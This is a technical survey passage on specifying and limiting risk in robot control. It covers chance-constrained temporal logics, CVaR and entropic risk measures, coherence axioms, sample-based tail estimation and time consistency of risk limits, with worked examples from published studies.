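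The same robustness can correspond to very different probabilities of violation. Suppose the drone's height at one moment is normally distributed with a mean 10 cm below the limit. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, the limit is five standard deviations above the mean, but if it is 20 cm, the drone exceeds the limit with probability 31%. Robustness can also mix units. If one predicate is measured in metres and another in metres per second, which has the smaller robustness depends on the scale the designer chose for each.

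### Three places for the probability

In probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), which Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, introduced, each predicate is a chance constraint. A predicate holds at time t if

P(λ(x) < 0) > 1 − ε,

where x is the signal's value at that time and λ is a function with random parameters, such as the weights of a learned classifier. Each predicate and each time can have its own ε. Beyond the predicates, "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" mean the same as in STL. If nothing is random, PrSTL reduces to STL.

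Negation in PrSTL reverses the sign of λ instead of the truth of the predicate, so a predicate and its negation can both fail or both hold. Suppose a drone is above or below a line with probability 0.5 each. With ε = 0.05, "below the line" and its negation, "above the line", both fail. With ε = 0.6, both hold. An engineer who reads "not unsafe" as "safe" can therefore be mistaken.

Chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL) and stochastic signal temporal logic (StSTL) also use chance constraints as predicates. *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yoo and Belta, 2015) uses the name PrSTL for a different language, which has a separate probability operator, as PCTL does. A system evaluates the event inside the operator using its run so far and its current beliefs.

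Risk STL, which Sleiman Safaoui, Lars Lindemann and co-authors proposed in 2020, applies a risk measure to each predicate. Han and colleagues use value at risk. For a predicate h(x) ≥ 0, they take the value that h falls below with probability ε, and the predicate holds if this value is at least zero. This condition is equivalent to the chance constraint P(h(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, but the value also serves as the predicate's robustness. If the corridor robot plans to drive 0.7 m from the centre line, its average margin is 0.3 m. At ε = 1% its robustness is 0.3 − 0.233 = 0.067 m. The planner can combine these robustness values using the usual rules for "and", "always" and the other operators, and look for the plan with the highest overall robustness.

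A designer can instead leave the STL formula φ as it is and put one probability around the whole of it:

P≥1−ε [φ].

As with an LTL formula under a single threshold, the probability applies to a complete run, so whether the specification holds depends on the joint distribution of events at different times.

### What the placement changes

Suppose a formula joins ten conditions with "and", and each holds with probability 0.99. By the same reasoning as Boole's inequality, *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) derives a lower bound on the probability that all ten hold, which is the sum of their probabilities minus nine, or 0.90. The actual probability is 0.90 if no two conditions ever fail in the same run, about 0.904 if they are independent, and 0.99 if they always fail together. All three cases meet a predicate-level requirement of 0.99, but only the last meets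 a requirement that the whole formula hold with probability 0.95.

"Always" is an "and" over time, so it has the same weakness. Sadigh and Kapoor simulated a drone that flies under a ceiling whose position it has to learn from its sensors. Their formula requires the drone, at every time step, to stay where it believes it is safe with probability above 0.95. Over 20 steps, Boole's inequality gives no guarantee, because the allowed failure probabilities add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1.

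The probability in a learned predicate applies to the system's current belief. In this example, the drone can meet the 0.95 requirement while heading for the ceiling if its belief about the ceiling's position is poor. At the first step, the drone's estimate of the ceiling was above the real one, and Sadigh and Kapoor note that the drone would have crashed if it had followed that estimate without updating it.

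A predicate-level requirement can be too strict when a formula contains "or". Suppose a box blocks exactly one side of a corridor, a robot cannot yet see which, and each side is free with probability 0.5. The formula "left is free or right is free" has probability 1. But the predicate-level version with a threshold of 0.9 is false, because it requires at least one side to be free with probability 0.9 or more.

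The more useful answer depends on when the robot has to choose a side. If it must commit now, it will hit the box half the time, and the probability of 1 is not useful. If it will see the box before it has to turn, it can always get past, and the predicate-level version rules out a policy that works. A designer can avoid the ambiguity by writing the formula about the robot's own run, as in "the robot passes without touching the box", and bounding the probability that the formula holds.

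Obstacles cause the same problem, because "outside a square" means "beyond at least one of its four sides". Suppose a robot near a corner is beyond the right side with probability 0.8 and, independently, beyond the top with probability 0.8. It is outside the square with probability at least 0.96, yet its probability of being beyond any one side is below 0.9. "Eventually" causes the problem too, because it is an "or" over time steps. If a lift stops at the robot's floor for exactly one of the next ten steps, each equally likely, it is certain to come, but the probability that it is there at any given step is only 0.1.

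A designer can still use predicate-level constraints to guarantee a whole formula. The planner chooses in advance one side for every "or" and one time for every "eventually". The formula holds whenever all the chosen predicates hold, so by Boole's inequality it holds with probability at least 1 − ε if their failure probabilities sum to at most ε. This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, but the method excludes every plan that relies on choosing a side later.

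### Computing a controller

With normal distributions and linear conditions, a predicate-level formula becomes an optimisation problem. Sadigh and Kapoor prove that, for a linear system with a convex cost, this problem is convex if the formula uses only predicates, "and" and "always". Such a formula requires every constraint to hold, so the program lists them all.

"Or", "eventually" and "until" need yes-or-no variables. To require that h be at least zero at some step from 0 to 10, the program introduces a variable z for each step, which is 0 or 1, and requires that at least one of them equal 1. It also requires

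h ≥ −M(1 − z)

at each step, where M is a very large number. If z is 1, this means h ≥ 0. If z is 0, it means h ≥ −M, which always holds. The solver thus chooses the step at which the condition must hold. Eleven such variables allow 2,048 combinations, and each further one doubles the number. A solver can usually discard most of them without trying them, but not always. In Sadigh and Kapoor's examples, each planning step took less than two seconds on a laptop-class processor.

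Most controllers replan as they run. In receding-horizon control, the program plans a fixed number of steps ahead, the system carries out the first step, and the program replans from the new state. This suits tasks with no fixed end, but it complicates a probabilistic requirement. Sadigh and Kapoor's program assumes that an "always" condition holds beyond the planned steps, where it cannot check. If every new plan gets its own 1% risk budget, the first step of each could use all of it, so the limit on total risk grows to 20% after 20 plans.

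Shrinking-horizon control keeps the end of the task fixed, so each new plan covers one step fewer. Sadegh Soudjani and co-authors have applied it to STL formulas under random disturbances. The planner can also track its remaining risk budget. If it starts with 1% and uses 0.05% on the first step, it has 0.95% for the remaining 19 steps. The total stays within 1% as long as a plan within the remaining budget exists, but there may be no such plan after a strong gust.

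A program that enforces a formula gives no guidance in that case. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, objects more generally that temporal logics combine all requirements into a single formula, although some matter more than others. Her example is a road with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, so both obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic may raise the risk of an accident. In her approach, each rule has its own risk measure and threshold, and a plan violates the rule by the amount its risk exceeds the threshold. A ranking of the rules then determines which plan is better, even if every plan violates at least one rule.

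Designers can also let a trained network set the level of risk. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) require a robot to cross a crowd with a probability of at least 1 − ε of hitting no one during the whole trip. They consider this joint requirement intractable to enforce directly, so they impose a separate constraint for each nearby obstacle. The network outputs a movement, a risk level and a safety margin, and a small optimisation program changes the movement as little as possible to satisfy the constraints. These constraints limit CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, so they are stricter than chance constraints. At a 1% risk level, a normal variable needs a margin of 2.67 standard deviations under CVaR, compared with 2.33 under a chance constraint. The joint guarantee holds only for suitable risk levels, so the network cannot set them freely.

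### Planning to reduce uncertainty

A robot's plan often affects how well it knows its position, though the discussion so far has assumed it doesn't. For example, a camera works better in a well-lit room, so a robot can satisfy a chance constraint by going somewhere bright first. This reduces the standard deviation of its position estimate, which in turn reduces the margin.

This makes the optimisation harder, because the covariance changes in a non-convex way from step to step. Han and colleagues solve this by describing the uncertainty with the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The chance constraints are convex in the precision for any ε below one half. The precision still changes in a non-convex way over time, so the planner only requires that it be no higher than the sensors would provide. The planner can therefore overestimate the robot's uncertainty but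 not underestimate it, so all the constraints still hold when the robot carries out the plan. Han and colleagues prove that the simplified problem has the same best plans as the original.

They tested the method in simulation on two tasks. In the first, a robot had 15 steps to reach one of two goals beyond a pair of obstacles, and its position was too uncertain for it to pass between them safely. In the second, the robot had to stay in its starting area until its uncertainty was low, move slowly while its uncertainty was high, and reach a goal within 35 steps. For comparison, they ran a gradient-based method from eight starting paths and kept the best result.

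| Task | Method | First valid plan | Total time | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the obstacles | Mixed-integer | 2.1 s | 83.0 s | 0.146 |
| Pass the obstacles | Gradient-based | Not reported | 170.1 s | 0.129 |
| Cautious motion | Mixed-integer | 1.9 s | 5.6 s | 0.0047 |
| Cautious motion | Gradient-based | None found | 204.1 s | −0.057 |

In the first task, the robot detoured to a light, passed between the obstacles and continued to the farther goal, which was also in the light. The formula contained no explicit requirement to gather information. In the second task, the gradient-based method found no valid plan, although one existed. The mixed-integer method found a valid plan within two seconds but took 83 seconds to find the best plan for 15 steps, which is too slow for replanning at every step.

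The robustness of 0.0047 is hard to interpret. The margins for speed, uncertainty and distance to the goal were all equal at the best plan, so the same number is a margin in three different units.

The proofs also rest on the strong assumption that every future measurement will exactly match its prediction, so the robot's estimate of its position follows the planned path. Real measurements differ from their predictions and move the estimate off that path. When this happens, the robot has to plan again, because the chance constraints hold only for the idealised sequence of beliefs.

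### Checking a whole formula from sampled runs

Predicate-level logics need a probability distribution for every predicate. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *pacSTL* that engineers have to specify these distributions again whenever the predicates change, even if the system stays the same. Their method needs only sampled runs and gives a guarantee for the whole formula.

The program first fits an ellipsoid around the sampled states at each time step, and these ellipsoids together form a tube. It then uses fresh samples to establish that a new run stays inside the tube at every time step with probability at least 1 − ε, by a procedure that errs with probability at most δ. For each predicate and time, it finds the smallest and largest values of h within the ellipsoid. For example, if the ellipsoid covers heights from 1.0 to 1.3 m, the robustness of "below 1.5 m" lies between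 0.2 and 0.5. The program combines these intervals with the usual rules. For "and", it takes the minimum of the lower ends and the minimum of the upper ends. The resulting interval contains the formula's robustness for every run inside the tube. All those runs satisfy the formula if the whole interval is above zero, and all violate it if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval includes zero, the answer is undefined.

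Krasowski and colleagues applied this to a simulated drone with random disturbances. Over five seconds, the drone had to stay below 1.5 m, stay above 0.85 m after the first second, and always keep either its speed or its rotation low. They used 1,500 runs to build the tube and another 1,500 to test it, with δ set to one in a billion. The robustness interval was 0.035 to 0.1305, so the drone satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − 0.0912, or about 91%.

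They compared this with a direct method that computes the robustness of each sampled run without the tube. The direct method gave a narrower interval, 0.0631 to 0.1195, and reduced the bound on the failure probability from 0.0912 to 0.0222. It took 6.6 seconds, including 6.1 seconds to generate samples, while evaluating the formula on the existing tube took 0.4 seconds. The tube can be reused if the designer changes a height limit, but the direct method needs new samples.

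The bound of 0.0912 is probably far too pessimistic. Krasowski and colleagues simulated another 150,000 runs, and all had robustness within the interval. The bound counts a run that leaves the tube as a possible failure, even if it leaves in a direction that hardly affects the formula, such as sideways when the requirement concerns height.

The drone results also show how loose Boole's inequality can be. For single time steps, the bounds on the probability of leaving the ellipsoid ranged from 0.0533 to 0.0846. Their sum over the 20 steps is more than 1, which gives no guarantee. But the bound for the whole tube was only 0.0912, so most runs that leave the tube must do so at many steps.

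In a second experiment, a ship used the method while sailing towards another vessel. The formula defined danger as the other vessel being ahead and on a possible collision course. The ship could begin evading when the upper end of the interval became positive, meaning danger was possible, or wait until the whole interval was positive. Each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average, because the program could move and rotate a precomputed tube.

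Krasowski and colleagues use the method only for verification and monitoring, and leave controller design to future work. Its guarantee also requires that the starting states and disturbances the system encounters in use have the same distribution as those in the samples.

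## Limiting the severity of failures with CVaR and other risk measures

A chance constraint does not distinguish a scratched bumper from a fatal crash if both violate the same condition. Suppose policy A causes a loss of 1 with probability 1%, policy B causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.9%, and neither causes any loss otherwise. Only B satisfies a 0.95% limit on the probability of failure, although its average loss is 90 times as large as A's. To account for severity, a designer can assign a loss to every run and limit a risk measure, which maps the distribution of losses to a single number.

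### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. At α = 5%, VaR is 0 for both policies, because each loses nothing in at least 95% of runs. B's VaR would still be 0 if it lost a million in each of the other runs.

CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For α = 5%, B's worst runs are the 0.9% of all runs with a loss of 100 and another 4.1% with no loss, so its CVaR is 0.9 × 100 / 5 = 18. For A, the same calculation gives 0.2.

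Some texts define CVaR as the average of the losses beyond VaR, which would give B a CVaR of 100. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) shows that this kind of definition gives incorrect results when many outcomes share the same value. The paper's own definition includes only enough of the probability at the threshold to bring the tail's total probability to α.

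Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that avoids computing VaR first:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α }.

Here Z is the loss and t can be any number. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(Z > t)/α times that amount from the second. The total therefore falls as long as P(Z > t) is greater than α, so the minimum is at VaR. For B, t = 0 gives 18 and t = 50 gives 59. A planner can choose t together with the controls, and this joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in the controls.

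CVaR sometimes adds little to the average loss. If failures are rarer than α and all other runs lose nothing, CVaR is the average loss divided by α. At α = 5%, it is 20 times the average for both A and B, so it ranks them in the same order. The rankings can differ when ordinary runs also have losses. A policy that loses 1 in every run has a higher average loss than B, but its CVaR is only 1.

### Entropic measures

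Entropic risk gives large losses extra weight through an exponential:

(1/θ) ln E[e^(θZ)].

The designer chooses the positive number θ. When θ is close to zero, the result is close to the average loss, and as θ grows, the result approaches the worst-case loss.

Entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, uses a tail fraction α instead and finds θ by minimisation:

EVaR_α(Z) = min over θ > 0 of (1/θ) ln(E[e^(θZ)] / α).

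EVaR is never below CVaR at the same α, and it can be far above it.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1% | 0.9% |
| Average loss | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| VaR, α = 5% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 0.2 | 18 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 53 |
| EVaR, α = 5% | 0.77 | 75 |

Both entropic measures can be infinite for heavy-tailed losses, in which very large values are rare but not rare enough to offset the exponential.

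### The coherence axioms

Philippe Artzner and co-authors proposed four axioms for financial risk in 1999, and a risk measure that satisfies all of them is coherent:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is at least as large as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed loss c to every outcome adds c to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
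- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR and EVaR are coherent, but entropic risk is not, because it violates positive homogeneity and so depends on the units. With θ = 0.01, B's entropic risk is 1.53 when its loss is recorded as 100. If the designer records the same loss as 1,000, in units a tenth of the size, and keeps θ the same, the entropic risk should be 15.3 but is 529.

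VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a combined loss can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs. Suppose two delivery robots each cause a loss of 100 with probability 4%, independently. At α = 5%, each has a VaR of 0. The probability that at least one of them causes a loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so their combined VaR is 100. An operator could therefore satisfy a VaR limit by assessing every robot separately, however many there are. Each robot has a CVaR of 80, and the pair has a CVaR of 103.2, well below the sum of 160.

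Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robots should use measures that satisfy these axioms. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover possible damage, and define the risk as the size of the deposit. Translation invariance means that adding a fixed cost of 50 raises the deposit by 50. They add two axioms. If two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum must equal the sum of their risks, and costs with the same distribution must have the same risk. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different values of α.

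Their examples show how other risk measures can lead to bad choices. In one, a controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 under the same disturbances. The first is never worse, but a robot that minimises the mean plus the variance chooses the second, which scores 3.4375 against 3.75 because its costs vary less. In another example, a robot using VaR at α = 30% accepts a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion to reduce a cost of 2 to 1.99.

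The second example is a good argument against VaR but a weaker one for the axioms, because the average cost satisfies all six without giving extra weight to the tail.

Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity suits low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The robot cannot perform the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean. Majumdar and Pavone also interpret the axiom to mean that running two robots together is no riskier than running them apart, which assumes that the robots do not interfere with each other. Two robots in one corridor can collide, which adds a penalty that neither would incur alone.

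Positive homogeneity is also open to dispute. Majumdar and Pavone defend it by comparing the scaling of losses to a change of currency, but a loss ten times larger may be more than ten times as bad if it bankrupts the operator. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied drop this axiom for a similar reason in their convex risk measures, which include entropic risk. In *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) work with coherent measures but think the best choice depends on the problem, including how easy the measure is to estimate from data. Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to give up, and the only one Wongpiromsarn requires for her ranked driving rules.

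### From CVaR to a chance constraint

Let g be a function that is positive when the system violates a condition, such as the distance by which a robot crosses a line. If CVaR_α(g) ≤ 0, then P(g > 0) ≤ α. This holds because CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes and VaR is the mildest of them, so VaR is at most CVaR. If CVaR is at or below zero, VaR is too, which by definition means that g exceeds zero with probability at most α.

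The reverse does not hold, since policy B satisfies the chance constraint P(loss > 0) ≤ 5% but has a CVaR of 18. The CVaR limit is also useful only if the function g can take negative values. If g is zero in every safe run, its CVaR can be zero only if violations have probability zero. A signed distance works because runs that stay well clear of the line offset those that cross it slightly.

For a normal distribution, the CVaR condition at α = 1% reduces the actual probability of violation to about 0.39%. A designer who wants only the chance constraint therefore loses some performance by using CVaR. But the CVaR constraint is often convex where the chance constraint is not, and it also limits how far the robot goes past the line.

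### CVaR as a worst case over models

CVaR also accounts for some errors in the probability model. Suppose an adversary can change the probabilities of the outcomes but cannot multiply any of them by more than 1/α. To maximize the expected loss, the adversary multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α, starting with the worst, until the new probabilities add up to 1. By then the adversary has used exactly the worst fraction α of the original distribution, so the new expected loss is CVaR_α.

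At α = 5%, the adversary can make outcomes up to 20 times as likely. For B, the probability of losing 100 rises from 0.9% to 18%, which gives an expected loss of 18. A limit on CVaR at 5% therefore also limits the average loss in every environment where no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as in the model.

Every coherent risk measure is the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. For EVaR, the set contains the distributions whose relative entropy from the model is at most ln(1/α), where relative entropy is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A designer can also specify a set of possible transition models directly.

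The factor of 20 applies to the probability of a complete run. If the true probability of a dangerous move is 10% higher than the model's estimate at every step, a run of 32 such moves is 21 times as likely as the model predicts, which exceeds that factor. CVaR also does not protect against an outcome with zero probability under the model, because 20 times zero is still zero.

### The risk of violating a whole STL formula

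STL robustness is a ready-made scale for severity. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2021) takes the negative of the robustness as the loss and applies a risk measure to it. The risk measure therefore applies to the whole formula, whereas risk STL applies a separate one to each predicate.

For example, if the VaR of this loss at α = 10% is −0.38, the robustness is at least 0.38 in at least 90% of runs. The usual min-and-max rules can underestimate how large a disturbance a run could withstand, but never overestimate it. A monotone risk measure computed from their results therefore never underestimates the risk.

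Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used the method in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* to compare four neural networks that steer a simulated car through a double left turn at 20 km/h. They ran each network 1,000 times from random starting positions, with noise in the steering. The car had to stay within 2.25 m of its path throughout.

The best network learned to imitate a conventional controller and met the requirement in 97.5% of runs. The next best, which used a learned barrier function, met it in 86.3%. The barrier-function network seemed to keep closer to the path on average, though the two averages' confidence ranges overlap. At α = 15%, VaR was between −0.258 and −0.168 m for the imitating network and between −0.125 and 0.135 m for the barrier-function network, so the imitating network was clearly less risky.

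The ranking changed when Lindemann and colleagues checked the same limit only from the tenth second onwards. The barrier network met the limit in all 1,000 runs, with a VaR of at most −0.944 m, compared with −0.168 m for the imitating network. The barrier network's large errors came from the first seconds, while it was recovering from a bad starting position.

### CVaR in a Markov decision process

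Křetínský and Meggendorfer study MDPs in which the value of a run depends only on the first target state it reaches. They show that linear programming can find the best CVaR in polynomial time. They use rewards, so the worst outcomes are the smallest, but the problem has the same structure for losses.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula suggests why this is feasible. For a fixed t, minimising the expected value of max(loss − t, 0) is an ordinary linear program over policies. For any one policy, the formula is piecewise linear in t, with breakpoints only at the possible losses, so it is enough to try those values of t. With five possible losses, this means solving five linear programs and keeping the best result.

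Choosing between two policies at random can produce a higher CVaR than either policy has alone. Suppose one policy always loses 10, and another loses 100 with probability 0.5% and otherwise loses nothing. Both have a CVaR of 10 at α = 5%. If the system tosses a coin to choose between them, the worst 5% of runs contain 0.25% with a loss of 100 and 4.75% with a loss of 10, and the CVaR rises to 14.5. Křetínský and Meggendorfer find that several CVaR limits together can force a policy to make no random choices. The program then has to search among combinations of fixed choices, which makes the problem NP-hard.

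Losses that add up during a run are harder too. The policy must keep track of the total so far, because an action that is acceptable when earlier losses are small may not be acceptable when they are large. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) cites algorithms that optimise CVaR for non-negative accumulated losses in exponential time. All these methods assess risk once, at the start, and re-evaluating it during the run can give a different answer.

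When the MDP is too large for linear programming, a designer can train a policy on sampled runs. Tamar and colleagues show that the gradient of CVaR is the average of

∇ log P(run) × (loss − VaR)

over the runs whose loss exceeds VaR. Training therefore makes bad runs less likely, in proportion to how far each exceeds VaR. It learns nothing from the rest, so at α = 5% only about 50 of every 1,000 simulated runs contribute.

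### Controllers with a CVaR barrier

The crowd-crossing controller of Wang and colleagues limits CVaR at every step through a barrier function h, which is positive while the robot is clear of an obstacle and zero when they touch. For obstacles that move predictably, the controller requires

rate of change of h + c × h ≥ 0,

where c is a positive constant. The robot may approach quickly while h is large, but h must stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

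Real obstacles move unpredictably, so the left-hand side is random. Wang and colleagues require its average over the worst fraction of obstacle movements to be at least zero. Each obstacle can go forward or swerve left or right, and its movement within each of these three modes is normally distributed. As with a chance constraint, the condition for each mode then requires the mean of the left-hand side to be at least a certain number of standard deviations above zero. The mean is linear in the robot's controls and the standard deviation does not depend on them, so a solver can quickly correct the network's proposed movement with a quadratic program.

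Wang and colleagues tested their controller in 500 simulated trips through a 12 m square with 20 moving obstacles. The robot reached its goal in 97.0% of trips and collided in 2.6%. An earlier CVaR barrier controller with a fixed risk level and no trained network collided in 45.4% of trips, and one that adjusts the risk level by a hand-written rule collided in 48.0%. Often no control input satisfied all the constraints of these two controllers, so they had no way to evade the obstacles. With 30 obstacles, which the new controller had not been trained on, it still collided in only 7.8% of trips.

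Adapting the risk level accounts for less than half of this improvement. When Wang and colleagues trained the network with both the risk level and the safety margin fixed, it succeeded in 84.8% of trips. Adapting the margin raised this to 92.0%, and adapting the risk level as well raised it to 97.0%. They did not test a version with chance constraints in place of CVaR, so the results do not show how much CVaR contributes.

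The formal guarantee does not explain the low collision rate either. The controller allows a total risk of 0.5 per step, and the theorem guarantees a safe trip of K steps with probability at least (1 − 0.5)^K. An average successful trip in the main comparison takes about 69 steps, so the guaranteed probability is below 10^−20. A tighter bound in the same theorem still gives less than one in a million. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of a safe trip of this length would require a risk of about 0.00015 per step. The controller also relaxes the constraints when it cannot satisfy them all, and it gets the true distribution of obstacle movements from the simulator.

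### Choosing the loss scale and α

Wongpiromsarn gives an example in which both choices matter. A car drives at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 m ahead. If it keeps its speed, it hits someone with probability 0.1%. If it slows gently, some pedestrians think it is yielding and step out, so the probability rises to 1%, but the impact is slower. She measures the loss as the squared speed at impact, which is 225 in the first case and 175 in the second.

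At α = 1%, CVaR is 22.5 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing. Slowing has the lower CVaR only if α is below about 0.13%. If the designer counted every collision as 1, it would never have the lower CVaR. (Braking to a stop or moving one metre sideways would avoid the collision altogether, at the expense of less important rules.)

A designer who is unsure of the loss scale can calculate how much the conclusion depends on it. B's CVaR at 5% exceeds A's whenever B's failure is more than about 1.11 times as bad as A's, so the exact figure of 100 hardly matters. For a language model, even deciding which of two harmful replies is worse may be hard.

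The value of α determines how much of the tail can influence a decision. In another example by Lindemann and colleagues, a delivery robot can choose among routes past obstacles whose positions are uncertain. At α = 10%, three routes have nearly the same VaR, about −0.25. At α = 2.5%, the upper bound on VaR is still −0.249 for one of them but about −0.085 for the other two. Under the worst-case reading, a designer who believes that the model may understate some probabilities by a factor of 50 has a reason to use α = 2%.

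### Estimating the tail

A small α makes CVaR hard to estimate, because only about nα of n sampled runs fall in the tail. Lindemann and colleagues use a bound for losses that always lie between two numbers a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR is at most the estimate plus

(b − a) √(5 ln(3/δ) / (nα)).

To keep this allowance to a tenth of the range at δ = 1%, a tester needs about 57,000 runs for α = 5%, 285,000 for α = 1% and 2.85 million for α = 0.1%.

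With 1,000 runs per network in the driving experiment, the allowance at α = 15% was 1.53 m. Lindemann and colleagues had capped the loss at 1.25 m, so the upper bound of 1.436 m on the imitating network's CVaR gave no information. They use VaR instead for the rest of the comparison.

The paper's formula for bounding VaR allows for an error of 5.1 percentage points in the estimated probabilities with 1,000 runs and δ = 1%. This error exceeds α = 5%, so the formula cannot give a finite upper bound at that level. The paper still reports figures for α = 5%, which are best read as estimates.

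Capping the loss makes the bound possible but removes some of the information that CVaR is supposed to capture. Under a cap of 1.25 m, a car that leaves its path by 10 m counts the same as one that leaves it by 3.5 m. Without a cap or some other assumption about the tail, no number of runs can rule out a very rare and very large loss. If policy B lost 10,000 with probability 0.009%, its CVaR at 5% would still be 18, but a test of 1,000 runs would have a 91% chance of recording no loss.

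## Keeping a risk limit consistent over time

A limit on CVaR or failure probability usually applies to a whole run, as the designer assesses it before the run starts. A system that replans during the run may apply the same limit again to the rest of the run. The new assessment can contradict the old one, even if the original plan allowed for everything that has happened since.

### A sure loss or a gamble

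Suppose a fair coin sends a system to state D or state U. In D it loses 10. In U it chooses between a sure loss of 4 and a 50% chance of losing 5.5. The designer wants the lowest CVaR over the worst 75% of outcomes (α = 0.75).

When CVaR is computed at the start, the worst 75% of runs are the 50% that go to D and the worse half of those that go to U. If the system takes the sure loss in U, CVaR is (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4) / 0.75 = 8. If it gambles, CVaR is (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 5.5) / 0.75 = 8.5, so the best plan is to take the sure loss.

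Now the coin sends the system to U, where the system computes CVaR again with the same α. The sure loss has a CVaR of 4 and the gamble has a CVaR of (0.5 × 5.5 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 ≈ 3.67, so the system prefers to gamble.

The preference changes because, at the start, D takes up 50 of the 75 percentage points, so only the worse half of U's outcomes count. Once the system is in U, the worst three quarters of U's outcomes count, including some runs in which the gamble costs nothing. If the system used α = 0.5 in U, it would compare 4 with 5.5 and keep to the plan.

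Chance constraints have the same problem. Suppose a delivery robot may get stuck on at most 5% of its trips. On 10% of trips, it finds the usual route blocked. It can then turn back or try a passage where it gets stuck half the time. If nothing else can go wrong, a plan to try the passage has a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% and meets the limit. But if the robot applies the 5% limit again when it reaches the blocked route, the passage's 50% risk is ten times the limit, so the robot has to turn back. Reapplying a limit can also allow too much risk, as with the controller whose permitted risk grew to 20% because each of its 20 plans had a new risk budget.

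### Consistent measures and consistent policies

Time consistency can be a property of risk measures or of policies. For risk measures, it applies to a family with one measure for each time, which assesses future losses given what has happened so far. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, define it by comparing two sequences of losses that are identical up to some later time. If the first is no riskier than the second from that time on, whatever state the system has reached, it must also be no riskier at the start. CVaR with a fixed α fails this test in the coin example because the gamble is riskier at the start, even though the two plans lose the same in D and the gamble is less risky in U.

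A policy is time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and its remaining part is still optimal at every later stage. Shapiro and Li (2026) point out in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that time consistency depends on which risk measures the system uses at the later stages.

An inconsistent measure can still lead to a consistent policy. If the sure loss in U were 3 instead of 4, it would be the better choice both at the start and in U.

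A time-consistent measure can also have an inconsistent optimal policy. Worst-case loss is time-consistent, but suppose the system in U can choose between losing 4 and losing 9. Because of D, the worst case at the start is 10 for both plans, so planning to lose 9 in U is optimal at the start but not once the system reaches U. Shapiro and Li trace such cases to measures that are not strictly monotone, meaning that their value can stay the same when some losses grow.

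Constraints can cause inconsistency even when every measure is an ordinary average. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) uses an example from Moshe Haviv in which a person wins a lottery with probability 0.1 and then either squanders or saves. The overall probability of bankruptcy must not exceed 30%.

| Situation | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
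|---|---|---|---|
| After a win | Squander | 50 | 100% |
| After a win | Save | 30 | 5% |
| After a loss | Squander | 20 | 40% |
| After a loss | Save | 10 | 20% |

At the start, the best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its probability of bankruptcy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%, and its average satisfaction is 14. But once the person has won, the 30% limit rules out squandering.

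### Committing to a plan or carrying the budget along

The simplest fix is to choose a policy at the start and never reassess it. The system in the coin example then takes the sure loss in U, even though a new calculation would favour the gamble. A trained network with fixed weights works this way, provided no planner overrides it during the run. But this approach doesn't specify how to choose a new plan if the model turns out to be wrong.

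Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that a system can replan without contradicting its earlier plan if the losses so far are added to the state. *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (Uğurlu, 2018) describes the method. As in the linear programs for CVaR, the method tries different values of the threshold t in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and keeps the best result. For each t, it adds the remaining allowance, t minus the losses so far, to the state. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, can then find the policy with the smallest expected excess over t.

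In the coin example, the best threshold is t = 4, and the system reaches U with its whole allowance of 4. The sure loss never exceeds the allowance, while the gamble exceeds it by 1.5 half the time, so the system takes the sure loss, as planned. The excess in D is 6, and the formula gives 4 + 0.5 × 6 / 0.75 = 8. With t = 0, the system would gamble, and the formula would give 8.5.

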